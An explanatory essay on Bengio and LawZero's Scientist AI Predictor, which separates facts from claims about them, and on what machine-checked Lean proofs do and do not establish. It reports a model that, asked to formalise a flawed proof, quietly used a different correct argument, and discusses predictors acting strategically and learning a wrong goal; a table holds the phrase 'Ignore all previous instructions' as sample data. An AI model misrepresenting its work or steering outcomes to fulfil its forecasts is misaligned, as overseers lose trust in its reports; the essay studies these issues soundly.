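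The test results are themselves observations, and they seem to provide the justification. If so, a generated verdict can count as evidence once someone has measured how often such verdicts are correct. The "risk expert" in the example has no measured record of accuracy, despite its name.

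## Can a model be trained to separate facts from claims about them?

Software around a model can record where each statement came from, so that nobody mistakes a guess for an observation. Ordinary training keeps no such record. A laboratory reading, a rumour and a line from a novel are all text to predict, and only the surrounding words distinguish them.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero to build a system whose training data marks the difference between facts and claims about them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called the Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030"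 and the output is 0.05. A language model, by contrast, calculates probabilities of the next token.

### Rewriting text as true statements

The Predictor works with yes-or-no variables, one for each statement that is definitely true or false. The statement about rain in Montreal has such a variable, even though nobody knows its value yet. "Hello!" doesn't have one because it makes no claim. Neither does "Red is the best color", which Bengio and colleagues read as an expression of preference.

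Most text therefore has to be rewritten before training, in a process called *contextualisation*. It turns every item into one of two kinds of record:

- A *factual observation* gives a measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven result. It uses *factual syntax*, which presents the statement as a property of the world.
- A *communication act* says that a particular source said or wrote something, and gives details such as the date and place of publication.

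*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses Ptolemy to show that attributing a false claim to its source produces a true statement. The Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

| Original text | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program prints 1,024 | The program's output was 1,024 | Nothing about the output |
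| The Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | The website stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| A web page says "Ignore all previous instructions" | The page contained these words | Why somebody wrote them |

When there is doubt, the process records a statement as a communication act. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

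The boundary isn't settled, though. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but researchers inferred that from the records of many patients rather than measuring it directly. Somebody has to decide how well supported a conclusion must be to count as a fact.

That decision matters because the design treats factual observations as certain. Suppose a jammed wind gauge reads zero and "The wind speed was zero" is recorded as a fact. By the rules of probability, no later evidence can lower the probability that the ideal predictor assigns to that statement. Recording "The gauge read zero" would be safer, since it is true and doesn't assert a wind speed. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to make rare errors, and recommend checks on the data and more cautious predictions where safety is at stake.

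### A separate variable for the claim

A predictor trained only on communication acts might learn nothing beyond who says what. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, for each record of a source claiming X, "X is true" be one of the latent variables the system uses to explain that record.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes other latent variables, for example that the source copied the claim or wanted to sell something. The Predictor assigns each a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they account for the data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio says this forces the network to assign a probability to the claim itself. He considers this important because almost all the data in subjects such as history and psychology are communication acts.

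The target of training is the posterior:

P<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = P<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, D<sub>n</sub>)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context that comes with the query, and D<sub>n</sub> is the set of *n* records. P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, the probabilities before any data, and it should favour explanations that take few words to describe. Q(*y* | *x*) is the Predictor's answer. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero if Q equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but they don't specify a particular loss.

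### An honest answer can be wrong

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answer should depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the effects of giving that answer. Such an answer can still be false if there is too little data, the prior is bad, or the model can't represent the true explanation. The network may also lack the computing power to approximate the posterior well.

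If nothing in the data shows that the railway timetable has expired, the posterior for a 9:14 train to Canberra should be high. The Predictor's answer is then honest, but it is wrong if the new timetable has no such train, and right only by luck if it has one. Honesty in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee knowledge.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent itself believes most probable. Bengio and colleagues instead compare the answer with an ideal posterior that the network may never have computed, so their "honesty" is closer to reasoning well from evidence than to sincerity. A network could fail their test by faithfully reporting a poor estimate, or pass it while its activations held information that never reached the output.

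The Predictor has the advantage of reporting how sure it is, not just the most likely answer. Statisticians have scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by sincerely reporting the probability of every outcome. Friedl and colleagues point out that Claudio Heinrich proved no such rule exists for reporting only the single most likely value. But scoring rules work only when somebody later learns the outcome, so they are little help with claims that nobody can check.

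### Forecasts that change the outcome

The "non-strategic" part of the definition is meant to rule out acting to make one's own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding similar behaviour, the designers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, so nothing that happens because of its answers can affect the same round of training.

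An honest forecast can still change what it describes. Suppose that if the system announces a probability *q* that a bank will fail, frightened customers make the actual probability 0.1 + 0.5*q* (the figures are invented). If the system announces 0.1, the actual probability is 0.15, so the announcement is wrong. If it announces 0.2, the actual probability is also 0.2. Bengio and colleagues express this condition as:

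*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*))

The term "do" means that the Predictor works out what would follow if the system made the announcement. Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once announced, and sometimes several would. For example, an alarming forecast might cause a run on the bank while a reassuring one prevents it. Either would come true if announced, so accuracy alone can't determine which to choose. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to ordinary software outside the Predictor. That software must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

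### Three sources, two answers

A small example shows how the posterior differs from imitation. Three sources, each right 80% of the time, report on a claim X that is initially as likely to be true as false. Anna and Ben say X is true, and Carla says it is false.

If the three made up their minds independently, the probability of these reports is:

- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if X is true
- 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if X is false

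The posterior for X is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

Now suppose Ben copied Anna. His report adds no evidence, which leaves one source on each side. The probability of the reports is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whether X is true or false, and the posterior is 0.5.

A model that merely reproduced the reports in proportion would affirm X two times out of three in both cases.

| What is known about Ben | Imitation | Posterior for X |
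|---|---|---|
| He decided independently | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| He copied Anna | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| He had an even chance of having copied her | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The last row needs another step because the reports are themselves evidence that Ben copied. Their average probability is 0.16 if he copied and 0.08 if he didn't, so the probability that he copied rises from one half to two thirds. The posterior for X is then (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.8) = 0.6. The Explainer is supposed to make this kind of calculation possible by proposing "Ben copied Anna" as a latent variable, so that the system can use the law of total probability to average over both possibilities.

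The difference grows with the number of copies. If another 997 people repeat Anna's claim, 999 of the 1,000 reports affirm X, and imitation gives X a probability of 99.9%. The posterior stays at 50% as long as the system identifies the repeated claims as copies of hers. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A predictor trained on contextualised data could learn more about the people who write such pages without assigning a higher probability to their claim.

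The comparison slightly understates what language models can do. A good model does more than count assertions, because predicting text well also requires accounting for who is writing and what they have probably read. Post-training can also push its answers closer to the truth. The example shows only that the usual pretraining objective doesn't require the model to output the posterior.

It also assumes that the Predictor already knows how reliable the sources are. With only the three reports, the Predictor couldn't tell a world in which X is true and each source is right 80% of the time from one in which X is false and each is right 20% of the time, because the reports have a probability of 0.128 in both. To choose between these worlds, it needs a prior that people are usually right, or factual observations that show how reliable these sources have been on other subjects.

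### Why facts might be the best explanation

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the most probable explanations will usually include both facts about the world and facts about who said what. Suppose a chemical compound dissolves in water. That one fact helps explain a handbook entry, a student's notes and a Japanese patent. An explanation without it would need a separate reason for each document, so it would take longer to describe and have a lower prior probability.

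Facts also constrain one another more than reports do. A compound can't both dissolve and fail to dissolve under the same conditions, but if one chemist says it dissolves and another says it doesn't, the records of what they said will both be true.

This argument is convincing for chemistry, where the facts affect what chemists write. It is weaker for a medieval king's private motives if every surviving account goes back to one chronicler, because adding "The king acted out of jealousy" might explain little beyond what the chronicler's habits already explain. That needn't cause an error, since an honest predictor should remain unsure about the king's motives.

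### Could "X is true" come to mean something else?

Even if a fact is part of the best explanation, training still has to teach the model to use "X is true" to mean that fact. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual syntax will keep its ordinary meaning even in subjects where no factual observations appeared in training. The most worrying alternative is that "X is true" comes to mean "well-informed sources would say X". This reading might explain the reports just as well, since what people write is more directly connected to what well-informed people would say than to the fact itself.

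The argument against such a change is that a statement has to fit with a lot of other data. It should get a similar probability when somebody rewords or translates it, and it should agree with what it implies and with the measurements. The same words also describe both the fact and what people claim, so giving them a hidden second meaning would make the explanation longer.

This is a good argument against arbitrary changes in meaning. For example, "dissolves in water" is unlikely to come to mean "dissolves in water on weekdays". The argument is weaker against the reading about well-informed sources, because experts' opinions also survive translation and experts mostly try not to contradict themselves.

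Measurements are more useful. Suppose every handbook gives a compound's melting point as 140°C, copied from the same faulty table, but a laboratory measures it as 152°C. The measurement is strong evidence against "The compound melts at 140°C" if the sentence is about the compound itself, but if it means that well-informed sources would say so, the handbooks still support it. Enough cases like this should teach the Predictor the ordinary meaning of such sentences in chemistry.

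If someone asks why a minister resigned in 1850, all the evidence consists of communication acts, because no instrument recorded the reason. Both readings may fit that evidence equally well, so the model has to carry the ordinary meaning over from subjects such as chemistry. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because people understand new sentences by combining familiar words in familiar ways, and current language models already do something similar. This is plausible, but truth probes that work for one kind of statement have often failed for another.

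They accept that these assumptions need testing, and suggest several checks:

- Compare answers in the two kinds of syntax, such as "The compound melts at 140°C" and "The handbook says that the compound melts at 140°C".
- Reword and translate statements, and see whether the answers change.
- Test whether the answers respect contradictions and implications.
- Use factual syntax in subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts.

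These checks can detect the reading about well-informed sources only if they include cases where such sources are wrong, because otherwise both readings give the same answer. In his talk, Bengio said that he couldn't completely rule out a change of meaning, and suggested comparing the latent variables' meanings with those of a normal language model. That comparison would catch a large change, but it could easily miss this one, because a normal language model learned its meanings from what people write.

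A more decisive test would use an invented world. Researchers could write records about two subjects, one with instrument readings and one with only reports. In the second subject, all the experts would rely on the same table, while other reports gave good evidence that the table was faulty. The researchers would then ask the Predictor for the probability of X, a claim based on the table, and the probability that an expert would say X. If it gave both a high probability, it would probably have either learned the wrong meaning for "X is true" or failed to follow the evidence. Asking whether the table was faulty, as a control, could help show which.

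### Disputed and moral claims

Philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualisation doesn't require an answer, because everyone can agree that a certain person said the sentence. They don't promise that the Predictor will discover moral truths if there are any, and they limit their argument for accuracy to claims with a definite truth value.

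That works for the record, but the rule about latent variables raises the problem again. Whoever designs the contextualisation process has to decide whether a claim that torture is wrong should lead the system to create a variable for "Torture is wrong". If it does, the Predictor will give the statement a probability even if no fact makes it true or false. If it doesn't, the system can report only what people think about torture. The same choice arises for "Canberra is a dull city".

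LawZero points out that the Predictor could still estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle. That question is often easier to answer, but someone else has to supply the principle.

### A posterior that nobody can calculate

Calculating the posterior exactly would require weighing every possible explanation of the data, which is far beyond any computer. Bengio and colleagues therefore state their results for the limit of increasing data and computing power. They assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers come arbitrarily close to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive, and they prove from this that unjustified confidence becomes rare.

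The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the assumption that Q converges to the posterior. Suppose an answer counts as unjustified confidence if Q is above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.9. Q then differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, so if nearly all answers are within 0.05 of the posterior, nearly none can be overconfident in this way. The result limits overconfidence relative to the posterior, not the truth. If misleading data make the posterior 0.99 for a false claim, the Predictor is supposed to answer 0.99.

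The same assumption allows a more precise treatment of uncertain events. Nobody can yet say whether a bank will fail next year, but "The posterior probability that the bank will fail is below 0.3" is already either true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. If Q is 0.25 and its error is at most 0.03, the posterior lies between 0.22 and 0.28, so the statement is true.

Researchers still need a way to establish that the error is at most 0.03 when they cannot calculate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work and recommend wide margins, or no answer at all, where a mistake would be dangerous. Researchers could at least check the error on small problems, such as the one with three sources, where they can calculate the exact answer.

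### Does the design escape the limits on eliciting latent knowledge?

Bengio said in his talk that the design doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The system might work something out and still answer "unknown". He argued that this would be acceptable for safety as long as people could trust its confident answers, since they could treat "unknown" as a reason for caution.

Bengio and colleagues say much the same in the 2026 paper. They claim to address the problem only partly, because the Explainer can reveal only what the system can put into words. The network might contain other states that affect its answers but don't correspond to any sentence. It might also reach conclusions that it never outputs and still meet their definition of caution. They argue that their case for safety doesn't depend on a full solution, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors,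 which they expect to be rare and which training would never directly reward.

The design improves on the usual set-up in one respect, by wording facts and claims about them differently. In the vault example, a reporter trained on people's judgements could answer the same question with either where the diamond is or where a person watching the video would think it is. Contextualised data use a separate sentence for each. "The diamond is on the pedestal" uses factual syntax, while "An observer said that the diamond is on the pedestal" describes a communication act. Training on both kinds of sentence gives a system more incentive to distinguish them.

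Friedl and colleagues nevertheless write that their results apply to systems like the Scientist AI. They say so in one sentence, without working through the design, and cite the earlier proposal by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The two 2026 papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

Their impossibility theorem about evaluators doesn't directly apply to the Predictor, because it covers training that rewards an agent for agreeing with an evaluator, and nobody grades the Predictor's answers that way. Also, only the posterior would minimise the loss that Bengio and colleagues require, so a simulator whose answers differed from the posterior would always score worse.

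But Friedl and colleagues also prove a version of the result for any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. Indifferent training may then produce a system with the wrong goal. For the Predictor, the two goals could be "give the probability that X is true" and "give the probability that well-informed sources would say X". If both give the same answers throughout training, the Predictor could learn either.

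Bengio and colleagues would answer that training favours the ordinary meaning of "true", because the prior favours the simpler explanation and the ordinary meaning should be the simpler one. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody has tested its assumption about meaning. Their requirement for the loss doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it guarantees the right probability for the variable named "X is true" only if that variable means what people think it means. Friedl and colleagues assume that this difficulty doesn't arise.

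The papers are therefore compatible. Friedl and colleagues deny that certain kinds of training can guarantee honesty, and Bengio and colleagues offer no unconditional guarantee. The likelihood of failure is still in dispute, and mathematics alone won't settle it.

### What exists so far

Nobody has published a working Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualisation "solely at the level of requirements" and give no algorithm for it. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with plans to test each component in turn. LawZero's research page lists the proposals and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations, but no results from training on contextualised data.

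The full design would also be expensive to test, because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model. They argue that the Predictor need not be less capable, because it could recover the probability of each next token by assigning probabilities to statements about how a text continues. They haven't shown this in practice.

They do suggest an experiment that takes less compute, which is to fine-tune an existing model on contextualised data and compare it with the original. The example with three sources would make a simple test. Researchers could tell both models that Ben copied Anna, then add more people who copied her. If the fine-tuned model's probability for X kept rising with each copy, it would still be treating repeated claims as independent evidence.

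## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

People who used the Predictor would have to trust that its training had worked. In mathematics, a system can attach a proof to its claim, and a small program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

### Statement, proof and kernel

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic and the axioms of mathematics. Formal proofs have so many steps that people use software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and its library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

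Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem apply_rule (p q : Prop) (s : p → q) (t : p) : q := s t
```

The brackets in the theorem `apply_rule` list what it takes as given: two propositions *p* and *q*, a proof *s* that *p* implies *q*, and a proof *t* of *p*. The statement to prove, *q*, comes after the last single colon, and the proof is `s t`. Lean treats a proof of *p* → *q* as a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*, so applying *s* to *t* gives a proof of *q*. Artemov's justification logic has the same rule, with *s*·*t* as the reason for *q*.

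A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof. Here it confirms that *s* takes a proof of *p*, that *t* is one, and that the result is a proof of *q*. If the author had written only `t`, the kernel would have rejected it, because *t* proves *p*, not *q*. For longer theorems, authors usually write short commands, which Lean expands into a full proof for the kernel to check.

Authors can also write `sorry` as a placeholder for a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` closes any goal, so anyone relying on a Lean file has to check that no `sorry` remains. They also have to check that the author hasn't added the conclusion as an axiom.

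### What acceptance establishes

If Lean's kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. This holds whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Checking a given proof only requires following its steps, so a program can do it even though no program can decide every sentence of arithmetic.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another user reduced it to a proof of a plain contradiction, from which anyone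 could prove any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report.

A separate checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because the copy used was a week old and had a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. Both points are fair, but de Moura's is more useful for deciding whether to trust a new proof, because a false proof has to get past each additional checker.

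By November there was a better checker, Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a proof that its checking method is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Turning a published proof into a formal one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Hales reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, this completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise.

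A proof can be enormous even if the kernel is small. The blog's author, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, tried to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile (pass through Lean without errors), and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

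On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

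Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers had Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. This fits the idea that formal checking catches sign errors, but it is weak evidence because the three withdrawals came from a single mistake and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. In an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalised every argument.

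### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People usually discover a mistake like this, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system.

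A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is harder to notice, because the statement can still be proved. For example, a continuous function *f* on a nonempty compact set K (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) reaches a maximum somewhere in K. Swapping two phrases in the conclusion of this theorem changes its meaning.

| Formal conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y |
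| ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | For every point y, there is a point x with a value at least as high |

Choosing *x* = *y* proves the swapped version for every function on every set, without continuity or compactness. For instance, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 has no maximum but satisfies the swapped version. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who glanced at the file would see all the expected symbols.

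Cruder failures also compile. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a file that defined "congruent number", a notion from number theory, simply as `True`.

Even a word-for-word translation can change a statement's meaning. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib, for convenience, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026).

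Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because if the code defined one of these groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem trivial.

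In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause "lasting damage".

### How accurate is automatic translation?

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models translate mathematics correctly. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and asked models to write each in Lean, without a proof. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Only GPT-5.2 scored the translations by the two newest models.

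| Translator | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages from Lean | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a draft from another model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Error messages from Lean helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but of the 149 extra translations that compiled, 67 failed the judges' test because they meant something else. Lean checks whether a statement is well formed, not whether it has the right meaning, so a model can remove an error by changing what the statement means.

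The judges made mistakes too. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed with the full set of tools, and found that 13 were faithful. For the two newest models, most of the failures seem to be judging errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed their 54 rejected translations and found only four real errors. This suggests the newest models translate textbook statements very well. But the reviewing method had missed about one error in six in an earlier check, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that passed. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen these statements in training. Research papers are probably harder because they introduce new definitions.

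Another check tests what a statement implies. If a function reaches its maximum on K, its values on K have an upper limit, but this doesn't follow from the swapped version. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses a language model to suggest such consequences, then tests whether the formal statement implies them. This method caught 89.6% of the mistranslations in the paper's benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. Checking only that the statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the mistranslations. However, software also has to translate the suggested consequences into Lean, and it may mistranslate them in the same way as the original statement.

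### The written proof may still be wrong

A formal proof of a paper's theorem doesn't show that the paper's ordinary-language argument for it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead of those in the argument it was given.

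Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. They say that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't say that the proof is wrong.

This resembles Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, in which a model often made programs faster while giving the wrong reason. A mathematician can ignore the mismatch if they only want to use the theorem, but not if they want to adapt the method to a new problem, because the method described in the paper may not work.

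### Programs, refunds and job applicants

Lean can also check proofs about software. One example is con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts makes sense within set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that this proof assumes set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a tool to prove that the two versions match, since the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

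A proof that a program meets its specification is also only as good as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An engineer who overlooks empty lists when reviewing a program could just as easily overlook them when writing its specification.

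Some rules and contracts translate well into formal logic. If a railway promises a refund to anyone whose train arrives more than 30 minutes late, the rule can be written as "delay > 30 → refund". Given a scheduled arrival at 12:10 and an actual arrival at 12:50, a checker can confirm that the railway owes a refund. But somebody has to decide whether a train counts as having arrived when it stops or when its doors open. A promise to take "reasonable care" is much harder to translate, because the translator would have to settle in advance what courts normally decide case by case.

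The arrival time isn't a matter of logic at all. If the station's clock was wrong, the proof is still valid and the conclusion may be false. Ordinary factual claims nearly always depend on premises like this, and the proof can't supply the evidence for them. It can limit how much doubt they add, though. The conclusion of a valid proof can be false only if at least one premise is false, so:

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − P(premise<sub>i</sub>))

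With two premises that are each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 90% likely. With ten such premises, it is only guaranteed to be at least 50% likely. A long, valid argument from fairly reliable premises can therefore leave its conclusion quite uncertain.

A valid proof doesn't rule out luck either. Lean would accept Smith's reasoning about the ten coins in Gettier's example, because his conclusion follows from his premises. But one of those premises, that Jones would get the job, was false, so the conclusion was true only by luck. Gettier cases like this one can't arise in pure mathematics as long as the axioms are true, because a valid proof then has no false premises.

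### What the proof shows about the model

Of the three links between output, inner state and world, a checked proof secures the one between output and world, which requires the output to make a definite claim. Lean's definitions fix what a formal statement means, regardless of what the model intended, if anything. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, since people gave the language its meaning. The proof also establishes that the statement is true, given the axioms. Checking it doesn't involve the model's inner state, so it leaves open whether that state tracks the truth and whether the output reports that state.

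The kernel receives only the file, so two models that submit the same proof get the same verdict, even if one worked out why the theorem holds and the other tried thousands of variations until the kernel accepted one. A model might also write a valid proof and, in a separate conversation, say that the theorem is false. To find out what a model believes, researchers would need the methods they use for any other claim, such as asking related questions or looking at its activations.

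A model that regularly proves hard theorems must have some ability to do so, since nobody finds long proofs by luck. The evidence for this ability is the model's record over many problems, including its failures, and not the kernel's acceptance of one proof. One could separately test whether the ability amounts to understanding by changing an assumption in the theorem and asking the model which step of the proof fails.

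People can also accept a result without understanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". The company plans to pay for workshops where mathematicians will try to understand the major results.
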